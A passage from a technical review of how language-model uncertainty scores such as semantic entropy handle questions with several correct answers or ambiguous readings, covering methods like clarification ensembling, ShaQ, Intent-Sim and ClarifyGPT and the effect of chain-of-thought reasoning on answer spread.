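However, the proof doesn't show that both truths are equally common, so someone who knows what kind of question they are asking can still learn something from the spread. Tomov and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing how much variety to expect among correct answers. If we knew that a question had exactly two equally good answers, the usual interpretation of entropy would be reversed, because an even split would indicate no error and a narrow spread would show that the model was giving one of them too rarely.

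Comparing several models has the same weakness. When asked to name one thing a fire needs, one model might always answer "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". They disagree as much as possible, but if the three answers are equally good, the average of their distributions is exactly right.

### A test with counts from Wikipedia

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions whose true answer distributions were known. They took questions from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several answers each, and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite them to ask for one answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

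They then estimated how often each correct answer should appear by counting passages in English Wikipedia. They searched for passages that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question. A language model then checked that each passage stated the relevant fact, because a passage that mentions both Steve Jobs and Apple may not say that he founded the company. For the *Frozen* question, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a true distribution of 67% and 33%. The finished datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

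They drew 30 samples per question and measured how well semantic entropy ranked the questions by the model's error. They used concordance, the chance that, of two questions, the one with higher entropy also has the larger error. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Each question in TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one correct answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
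|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy did well on TriviaQA but barely beat guessing on MAQA\*. Results were slightly better on AmbigQA\*, perhaps because more of its questions have one dominant answer. Its true distributions have an average entropy of 0.64 nats, compared with 1.11 for MAQA\*. On questions whose true entropy was very high, many of the scores ranked the model's errors in the wrong order.

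Other kinds of score also failed on MAQA\*. Disagreement among the three base models had a concordance of 0.85 on TriviaQA but only 0.51 on MAQA\*. Small networks trained to predict the error from a model's internal representations reached at most 0.64 on MAQA\*, and linear predictors reached at most 0.65.

The problem was worse in larger models. For the base versions of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA\* fell from 0.69 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. A small model often knows none of the correct answers, so its spread mostly reflects ignorance. If this trend continues, spread on questions with several correct answers will be an even poorer guide to what the strongest models don't know.

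The experiment also adds to the evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. The instruction-tuned models had an entropy of zero on most questions, including many with several correct answers, and their answer distributions were further from the true ones than the base models' were. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the base models saw four example questions in the prompt and the tuned models saw only an instruction to answer in one word or phrase.

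### Are Wikipedia counts a fair standard?

The low concordance figures depend on treating frequency in Wikipedia as the truth, which is open to doubt. Elsa has about twice as many matching passages as Anna, but that hardly makes her twice as good an answer. A model that is always right can even score badly by this standard. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer missing from the samples, so a model that answered "Elsa" every time would have an error of about 0.9 nats. The even guess about sotorasib, which is wrong half the time, has a smaller error of 0.69 nats.

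Tomov and colleagues argue that a model trained on unlimited data would match the frequencies in that data, so the reference distribution should come from a similar body of text. They cite earlier work showing that models' answer probabilities correlate with such frequencies. They repeated the counts with two other large text collections and got similar distributions. The concordance for Gemma 3-12B stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA\* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*. The concordance fell further when they allowed for uncertainty in the counts.

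These checks suggest that the counts reliably measure how often people write about each answer, but they don't establish that a good model should answer in those proportions. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach those proportions even with unlimited data. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses both datasets because the counts don't depend on any model's predictions. That independence is an advantage, but it doesn't make the counts the right standard.

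Studies that count any valid answer as correct also find that spread becomes less informative, though the loss is smaller. In the triplet study, the prediction-rejection ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on questions with several correct answers, which is still well above guessing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found weaker error prediction on ambiguous questions. The near-random results are therefore probably due in part to the Wikipedia standard. The proof doesn't depend on that standard, since an even split between Elsa and Anna contains no wrong answers and the sotorasib split contains ten wrong answers, however often Wikipedia mentions each name.

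### Asking for every answer

Yang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the original MAQA study. They built 2,042 questions about world knowledge, mathematics and common sense, each with more than one correct answer, and found that consistency between responses predicted correctness about as well on these as on questions with one answer. Averaged over five models, the AUROC for consistency was 0.79 on single-answer questions and 0.78 on multi-answer ones. The AUROC for entropy, which they calculated from the probabilities of the first token of each answer, fell from 0.66 to 0.61, but entropy remained useful.

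The difference lies mainly in the task, because Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once. One of their questions was who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. A model that has learned the answer should list Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden in every sample. If asked for only one judge, the same model might name a different person each time. Asking for the full list leaves only one correct answer, so disagreement between samples again suggests that the model hasn't learned it.

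The two studies also define success differently, so their results are compatible. Yang and colleagues tested whether a score could separate correct responses from incorrect ones, whereas Tomov and colleagues tested whether it could rank distances from a true distribution. Models in the MAQA study also differed widely, which its averages don't show. On world knowledge, the AUROC for consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for Qwen1.5-7B but rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B.

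Asking for a list works best when the question has a short, definite set of answers. It would help less with a question about desert animals, because two accurate lists could differ almost completely.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on the original AmbigQA questions, without asking for a list. The AUROC for consistency was 0.82 on both the clear and the ambiguous questions. They explain that the model usually chose one interpretation and gave one answer, so ambiguity had little effect on the score. This is more evidence that questions people mark as ambiguous often do not produce a wide spread.

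### Judging the answers instead of comparing them

Another approach is to check whether each sampled answer is acceptable instead of whether the answers agree. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", which could refer to a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. A model that gives a different sensible answer in every sample and a model that gives different nonsense in every sample both have the highest possible semantic entropy. A third model that repeats the same nonsense has an entropy near zero and looks reliable.

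Their score, PROBAR, is the share of sampled answers that a judge considers adequate under any plausible reading of the question. It would be 1 for the model with sensible answers and 0 for the other two. The judge can be a person, but most of their experiments used a Mistral language model with 12 or 22 billion parameters, which did not see the reference answers.

Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on four sizes of OPT, with ten samples per question. The tests covered ambiguous and clear questions about a passage, ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR predicted whether the model's main answer was correct better than semantic entropy did in every test except OPT-13B on AmbigQA. The OPT models' answers to AmbigQA questions differed mostly in wording, so variety among correct answers inflated semantic entropy less.

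The advantage on clear questions probably comes from detecting wrong answers that a model repeats, which a measure of agreement can't do. On 50 ambiguous questions that Ilia and Aziz labelled by hand, PROBAR with the automatic judge outperformed semantic entropy even when a person grouped the answers for semantic entropy, so imperfect grouping can't explain the difference.

The method depends on the judge, which agreed with the human labels on only 76% to 77% of the sampled answers about passages. Ilia and Aziz did not check the judge's labels directly on AmbigQA, where it had to rely on its own knowledge. Because the judge was a newer model than the ones it was judging, some of the improvement there may come from its better knowledge. A system that already uses its strongest model to answer questions would have no better-informed model to use as a judge.

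PROBAR avoids the limit set by the proof because the judge supplies information that isn't in the histogram. Ilia and Aziz suggest combining it with semantic entropy, so that varied answers would indicate legitimate variety if they are adequate and ignorance if they aren't. But even a perfect judge couldn't distinguish "What is a date?" from a request for a desert animal. Both would produce varied, adequate answers, though only the first might call for a clarifying question. Telling them apart requires information about how the model interpreted the question, which methods that sample readings try to obtain.

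## Separating ambiguity from ignorance by sampling readings

A histogram of answers doesn't show which reading of the question led to each answer. To find out, researchers can have a model write several more specific versions of the question, then sample answers to each one. If the answers are consistent within each version but differ between versions, the question is probably ambiguous. If the answers to every version vary as much as the answers to the original question did, the model may not know the answer.

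### Splitting the entropy in two

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this comparison into a calculation:

1. Ask a language model for clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the US and another France. If the question is already clear, the model should return it unchanged.
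2. Add each clarification to the question and sample several answers.
3. Group equivalent answers into clusters.
4. Compute the entropy of the answers to each version, and take the average. This is the entropy within readings.
5. Pool all the answers, compute the entropy of the pool, and subtract the average from step 4. The remainder is the entropy between readings.

In symbols, with *q* for the question, *d* for a reading, and *A* and *D* for the answer and reading as random quantities:

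$$H(A \mid q) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{d} P(d \mid q)\,H(A \mid d)}_{\text{within readings}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(A; D \mid q)}_{\text{between readings}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between answers and readings, which is never negative and measures how much knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Two questions from the previous section show the extremes. The sotorasib question has only one reading, so its two versions are paraphrases.

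| Question | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | All Tbilisi | All Atlanta | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which protein does sotorasib target? | Half G12C, half G12D | Half G12C, half G12D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The total is ln 2 in both cases, but it divides differently. This is consistent with the proof that no score based on the histogram can separate such questions, because the proof covers only answers to the original question, and asking new questions adds information.

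Many questions fall between these extremes. In the World Cup example, the model split 70–30 between two readings and sometimes named a wrong country. The total entropy was 0.90 nats, of which 0.29 came from the mistakes and 0.61 from the difference between the readings.

That calculation weights each reading by how often the model adopts it. A list of clarifications has no such weights, and the simplest choice is to weight them equally. This makes the method much more sensitive to unlikely readings. If the model adopted the "which cities" reading only 2% of the time and made no mistakes, the entropy of its ordinary answers would be 0.10 nats, but weighting the two readings equally would give 0.69 nats. The drawback is that a far-fetched reading counts as much as a likely one.

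The method separates ambiguity from other causes of varied answers, but the entropy within readings can reflect either ignorance or a choice of good answers. If someone asks for one princess in *Frozen*, an even split between Elsa and Anna occurs within a single reading, so it adds to this entropy just as a guess about sotorasib does. Hou and colleagues interpret this entropy as the model's own uncertainty only under the assumption that ambiguity is the sole legitimate reason for answers to vary.

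Small samples can also make ignorance look like ambiguity. With one answer per version, the entropy within readings is always zero, so any disagreement counts as ambiguity. Sampling more answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model guesses evenly among four answers for every version of the question. With three versions and five answers to each, the estimated disagreement between readings averages about 0.27 nats, although the true value is zero.

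### Tests on questions and instructions

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each version of a question ten times at a temperature of 0.5. They also built AmbigInst, a set of 25 short tasks, 15 of which have ambiguous instructions. In one, the model has to put the objects on a table in ascending order, but the instructions don't specify whether to sort by size, weight or price.

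The table gives AUROCs for detecting ambiguity. In the second row, the model simply stated the probability that the input was ambiguous.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Stated probability of ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Entropy between generated readings | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Entropy between the dataset's own readings | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The improvement over semantic entropy seems to come from varying the readings, not just the prompt. When Hou and colleagues instead varied the worked examples in the prompt and measured how the answers differed, the AUROC on AmbigQA was between 0.53 and 0.56.

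The method also found an ambiguous problem in a standard set of grade-school maths questions. On holiday, John spent 6 hours boating, 3 hours swimming and 6 hours watching shows. "This" was 30% of his time, and he spent 40% sightseeing. The problem is to find how many hours he spent sightseeing. If "this" means only the shows, his activities took 20 hours in total and he spent 8 of them sightseeing. If it means all three activities, the total is 50 hours and he spent 20 of them sightseeing. The dataset's only accepted answer is 20.

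### When the second reading never appears

If the clarifying model produces only one reading, the entropy between readings is zero, however ambiguous the question is. For the question about the face on the ten-dollar bill, a model that produces only the American reading would return the question unchanged or specify the US. The clarifications can therefore collapse onto one reading, as ordinary answers do, before the model answers anything.

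A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the score is zero for all clear questions, and above zero for an ambiguous question only if the model finds a second reading with a different answer. If it does so for a share *f* of the ambiguous questions, the AUROC is 0.5 + *f*/2. A value of 0.717 would then mean that the model found a usable second reading for only 43% of them. (In the actual test the clear questions averaged 0.28 nats, so false alarms also lowered the score.)

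The last row of the table supports this explanation. Supplying the dataset's own readings raised the AUROC on AmbigQA from 0.717 to 0.898, with the same model answering. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, because annotators had written several readings only for the questions they labelled ambiguous. Even so, finding the readings seems to be a bigger obstacle than answering them. Supplying the readings made less difference on AmbigInst, where the ambiguities are more obvious.

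Training can help a model find more readings. Hou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA's clarifications in under ten minutes on four GPUs. The trained model's clarifications gave an AUROC of 0.671, not far below GPT-4's. Saparina and Lapata's small model also found far more readings of database requests after training.

Even with a complete list of readings, the method can miss an ambiguity if the model can't answer them. If it gives the same figure for both players named Clay Matthews, the entropy between readings is again zero. A clarifying model could also make a clear question look ambiguous, for example by narrowing the *Frozen* question to the older princess in one version and the younger in another.

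### Similar answers and ambiguous phrases

Later methods keep the two-stage design but change how they compare the answers or generate the readings. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer clusters with degrees of similarity, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly the same answer instead of having to be classed as either the same or different.

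A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. These similarities form a matrix. Dividing this matrix by the number of answers makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2.

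| Similarity of two answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The rest of the calculation still subtracts the average entropy within each reading from the entropy of all the answers. Like the earlier method, this spectral method needs a good list of readings, but it also assumes that numerical similarity tracks the differences that matter. That assumption could fail for answers such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, which look almost identical but name different targets.

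Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, instead generated the readings phrase by phrase. Their method, ShaQ, has a model pick out the ambiguous phrases in a question, generates three interpretations of each phrase, and samples five answers to every combination of interpretations. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

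ShaQ also assigns each ambiguous phrase a share of the entropy between readings. In an invented example, clarifying "the man" alone removes 0.4 nats, clarifying "the bank" alone removes 0.6, and clarifying both removes 0.7. Clarifying "the man" therefore removes 0.4 if done first but only 0.1 if done second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The share for "the bank" is the average of 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.45. These averages are called Shapley values, and they always add up to the total, here 0.7. A system could use them to decide which phrase to ask about first.

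Both papers compared their methods with clarification ensembling on AmbigQA. The table's last column shows the spectral method for Walha and colleagues and ShaQ for Lee, Yoon and Lee.

| Study | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.549 | 0.717 | |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 14B | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
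| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-4 | 0.572 | 0.607 | 0.658 |

Clarification ensembling beat semantic entropy every time, but neither later study came close to the original 0.717. In the GPT-4 test it did no better than simply measuring repetition among ten answers, which scored 0.609. A likely reason for the lower scores is that Hou and colleagues gave the clarifying model the 16 example questions most similar to each new question, while Lee, Yoon and Lee used the same three examples throughout and half as many answers per reading. Chance may also have contributed, since an AUROC of about 0.65 on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08.

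The new methods did much better on AmbigInst, where the ambiguities are more obvious. The spectral method reached 0.864 with Phi-4 and 0.860 with Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.717 and 0.697 for clarification ensembling. Part of the gain probably comes from measuring similarity, since a similarity-based score that used no clarifications reached 0.759 with Phi-4.

ShaQ's largest gain was on AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. With GPT-5.4-mini, its AUROC was 0.777 on 150 pairs, compared with 0.554 for clarification ensembling. The Shapley values can't explain the gain, because they add up to the same entropy between readings that clarification ensembling measures. The gain must come from finding ambiguous phrases first and combining their interpretations. On AmbigQA, however, GPT-5.4-mini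 did slightly worse with ShaQ (0.636) than with clarification ensembling (0.646).

### Simulating the user's reply

These methods detect ambiguity, but an ambiguous question doesn't always call for clarification. The model may already have guessed the right reading, or it may not know the answer even after the user explains what they meant. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi therefore try to predict which answers a clarifying question would improve.

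Intent-Sim has the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user, at a temperature of 0.5. A smaller model groups equivalent replies, and the entropy of the groups is the score. In one example, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether the person means awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated users mean awards won and 20% mean nominations, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Unlike a list that weights all readings equally, the simulated replies give some indication of how likely each reading is.

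Zhang and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA, AmbiEnt and English-to-French translation. In the translation task, for example, "trunk" in "There, on the trunk" needs a different French word depending on whether it means part of a car or a large case. The AUROCs below measure how well each score identified the answers that clarification would improve. For "asking", the model judged whether it needed to ask a follow-up question.

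| Task | Model | Asking | Entropy of answers | Intent-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-3 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Questions | Llama-2 7B | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Questions | Llama-2 13B | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.570 |
| Inference | Llama-2 7B | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.531 |
| Inference | Llama-2 13B | 0.462 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.371 | 0.531 | 0.512 |

Intent-Sim was the best of the methods tested in four of the six settings, but often by a small margin, and no score was high. A more practical comparison limits how many questions can be clarified. Clarifying every AmbigQA question raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. Clarifying a random 30% of the questions would achieve 30% of that gain, while choosing the 30% by either Intent-Sim or the entropy of ordinary answers achieved 49%.

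Intent-Sim's results may be modest partly because it never tries to answer the clarified question. A high score can indicate that users might mean different things, but not that the model could use their reply to answer correctly. The models are also old, and later ones may simulate users better.

### From different programs to clarifying questions

For code, one can work in the opposite direction by sampling programs first and then inferring the readings from their differences. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this. A language model writes a few test inputs, and a program makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The system then samples several programs for the task and runs them all on these inputs.

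If every program gives the same outputs, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it groups the programs by behaviour, takes one from each group and prompts the language model to identify what in the task could explain the differences. The model then writes clarifying questions. For a request to sort a list, some programs might use ascending order and others descending, so the natural question is which order the user wants. The system adds the user's answers to the task description and generates a new program.

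Mu and colleagues tested this on 427 of the MBPP tasks. With GPT-4, the system flagged 140 tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered them, three people per task. The share of all tasks that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, and from 51.5% to 60.2% on a stricter set of tests. In a larger experiment with simulated users, the average share solved across four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8% for GPT-4 and from 58.6% to 67.2% for ChatGPT.

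These gains probably overstate what ordinary users would see. Both the people and the simulated users could see the tests that the final program had to pass, so their answers could reveal details that an ordinary user might not have thought about. Access to the tests doesn't account for the whole gain, though. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every task, solved 73.8% of the MBPP tasks, compared with 78.7% for ClarifyGPT with simulated users.

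The results also don't show that the 140 flagged tasks were ambiguous. Programs can differ because some contain bugs, and a user who explains the expected outputs helps fix those too. For someone who only wants a working program, it may not matter much whether the cause was ambiguity or bugs. It is a more serious problem when the sampled programs all follow the same wrong reading, because the system then doesn't ask the user anything.

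### Asking for several readings in one reply

A researcher who needs a list of readings of a question can sample them one at a time or ask for several in a single reply. Independent samples tend to repeat the most likely reading, while a model that lists several in one reply can avoid repeating those it has already listed.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches on grade-school maths problems. The model generated solutions independently, gave several in one reply, or gave one at a time with its earlier ones in view. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

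| | Independent | In one reply | One after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Distinct word sequences | 44.5% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| Distinct calculation steps | 34.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Different final answers per problem | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

When asked for variety, the model changed its wording and working but hardly ever its final answer. This is encouraging for ambiguity detection, because a clear question should keep one answer however the model reaches it. The pattern didn't hold for every model. When Qwen3-14B produced solutions one after another instead of in independent samples, its accuracy fell from 94% to 73% and the number of different answers rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Troshin and colleagues did not test ambiguous questions, so their results don't show whether a list contains more readings than independent samples do.

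Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, also ask for a probability with each response, typically requesting five responses per prompt. Their explanation of why this should help starts with how people rate responses during post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, people tended to rate the more typical response, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, as more helpful.

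If training rewards typical text in this way, then among equally good responses it raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the base model and π\* is the trained one. α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Training has an effect like lowering the temperature. With γ = 3, for example, a base model that split its samples 70–30 between two equally good readings would split them 93–7 after training. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a whole distribution avoids this, because the most typical response to such a request is a varied list.

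When asked to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a divergence of 0.12. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. These tasks have many good answers, so the results are only indirect evidence that the method would uncover a neglected reading.

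The benefit may not come from the stated probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers did about as well as one that also asked for probabilities, or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Moving the requests to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, made more difference than adding probabilities, lowering coverage to 76.3% and 77.6% respectively.

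A model that has to give five readings of a question will usually give five, even if the question is clear, so the length of the list is weak evidence of ambiguity. Answering each reading helps check whether the differences matter. If someone asks for the capital of France and the model invents a distinction between France and mainland France, the answer to both readings is still "Paris", so the entropy between readings is zero.

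### What the extra samples cost

The methods differ greatly in how many replies they need per question. The table does not count the requests used to write the readings and group the answers.

| Method | Sampled replies per question |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 1 |
| Plain sampling | 10 |
| Intent-Sim | 10 |
| Clarification ensembling, 3 readings with 5 answers each | 15 |
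| ShaQ, with one, two or three ambiguous phrases | 15, 45 or 135 |
| Spectral method, up to 10 readings with 10 answers each | up to 100 |

ShaQ needs three times as much compute for each additional phrase because it answers every combination of interpretations. Some combinations make little sense, such as a bank robber walking into a riverbank, because the method interprets each phrase separately. But it can generate the answers in parallel. The main AmbigQA experiments by Lee, Yoon and Lee used about 20,200 requests across all the methods compared and took 25 minutes.

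Asking the model whether a question is ambiguous takes by far the least computation, but it did badly in the same study. GPT-4's stated probability that a question was ambiguous had an AUROC of 0.524 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.658 for ShaQ. On AmbiEnt, asking scored 0.508 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.455 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.429 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ShaQ scored between 0.72 and 0.78 with all three.

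This was a weak way to ask, because the prompt allowed only a number as the answer. ShaQ also begins by asking a model what is ambiguous, but it provides worked examples, has the model name the ambiguous phrases, and then checks whether different interpretations of those phrases change the answer. A fairer test would add the same examples to the direct question and let the model list possible readings before it judges. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, so a better prompt might close part of the gap with a small fraction of the computation.

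## Direct answers compared with chain-of-thought sampling

Most of the experiments described so far asked models for short answers with no written reasoning. Many current models write a long chain of thought before answering, which changes what the spread of their answers measures. This reasoning could make ambiguity easier to detect if the model interprets the question differently across samples, or hide it if the model chooses the same interpretation every time.

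### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

A researcher who reports the uncertainty of a reasoning model could be measuring any of three things.

1. **The spread of direct answers.** The model answers many times without writing out any reasoning.
2. **The spread of final answers over many chains.** The model writes a new chain each time, and the researcher compares only the final answers.
3. **The answer probabilities after one chain.** The researcher keeps the text of a single chain fixed and looks up the probability of each answer that could follow it.

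With *r* for the text of a chain, the second and third are related by

$$P_{\text{chains}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The left side is the second distribution, and the last factor on the right is the third. Nobody can sum over all possible chains, so researchers estimate the left side by sampling.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" and 60% of its chains begin by describing Georgia as a country and 40% as a US state. Under either reading, the model then gives the matching capital with 99% probability.

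| Distribution | Tbilisi | Atlanta | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Final answers over many chains | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Answer probabilities after one chain about the US state | 1% | 99% | 0.06 |

In the last row, the model looks certain, although a fresh chain would lead to the other city more often than not. Twenty answers sampled from the end of that chain would have an 82% chance of all being "Atlanta". The ambiguity shows up only when answers from different chains are compared. As with clarified versions of a question, subtracting the average entropy within chains (0.06) from the total (0.67) leaves about 0.62 nats between them.

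The first row can't be worked out from the other two, because reasoning might lead a model to consider a reading it rarely adopts when answering directly, or to drop one it often adopts.

The first few words of a chain can greatly affect the rest. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that openings such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently lead to longer chains with more backtracking. Those openings affect the style of the reasoning, but it is untested whether the first sentence similarly determines how the model interprets an ambiguous question.

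Direct answers can also be hard to get from a reasoning model. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with their thinking mode switched off and found that they often still wrote visible reasoning before the answer, more so on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. A researcher who relies on the switch may therefore be comparing long chains of thought with short ones rather than with direct answers.

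### Why an answer looks certain after a chain

When a model answers directly in one word, that word's probability is close to the share of samples that would contain it, so one set of probabilities can replace many samples. This doesn't work after a chain of thought, because the chain has usually already revealed the answer.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared two ways of identifying wrong answers, by the probability of the model's answer and by the agreement among ten sampled answers. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

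| Questions | Answer probability, direct | Answer probability, after a chain | Agreement, direct | Agreement, after chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| Expert-level problems | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| Mathematics | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

For direct answers, the probability was a better guide than agreement on all four sets of questions. With reasoning, agreement was the better guide, and it improved on every set except pet breeds. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's accuracy on pet breeds, a task that mostly depends on recognising what is in the picture.

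In one example, a model asked to read a length from an image answered 3 inches instead of 2, both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the chain of thought converged on it, and ended higher than without reasoning. Across the datasets, the probability of the answer tended to rise whether or not the answer was correct, but agreement did not.

To find the cause, Welch and colleagues deleted every exact mention of the predicted answer from the chains for 3,900 general-knowledge questions and recalculated the answer's probability. This raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers, while deleting the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the difference from direct answers therefore arose because the model had already written its answer in the chain.

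The size of the effect varies between models. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), answer entropy after a chain of thought detected errors no better than chance for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (AUROC 0.492), but still detected them with an AUROC of 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another reasoning model.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

If probabilities after a chain of thought are unreliable, the natural alternative is to sample many chains and compare their final answers. This works best if mistakes scatter across different answers, as the inventors of self-consistency supposed. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) tested whether they still scatter when a model reasons at length. Earlier work by Ding and by Tan and colleagues had found that samples can agree on a wrong answer, but had not isolated the effect of reasoning.

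In most comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones, the models also differ in training and often in size. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3, which can run with its thinking mode on or off using the same weights. The experiment used versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and kept the prompt, the temperature of 0.6 and the grading the same in both modes. Counting each mode as a separate model, there were four Qwen3 models and four from two other families. Each of the eight answered 1,171 problems eight times.

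The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of those give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight samples are right, four give the same wrong answer, and the last two give two other wrong answers. Then *n* is 6 and the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. The index is the chance that two wrong samples agree. The earlier table of five measures includes the same measure for all samples.

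| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

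The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If the switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the two models share a family and answered the same problems. Four of the ten increases are also uncertain, since their 95% intervals include zero.

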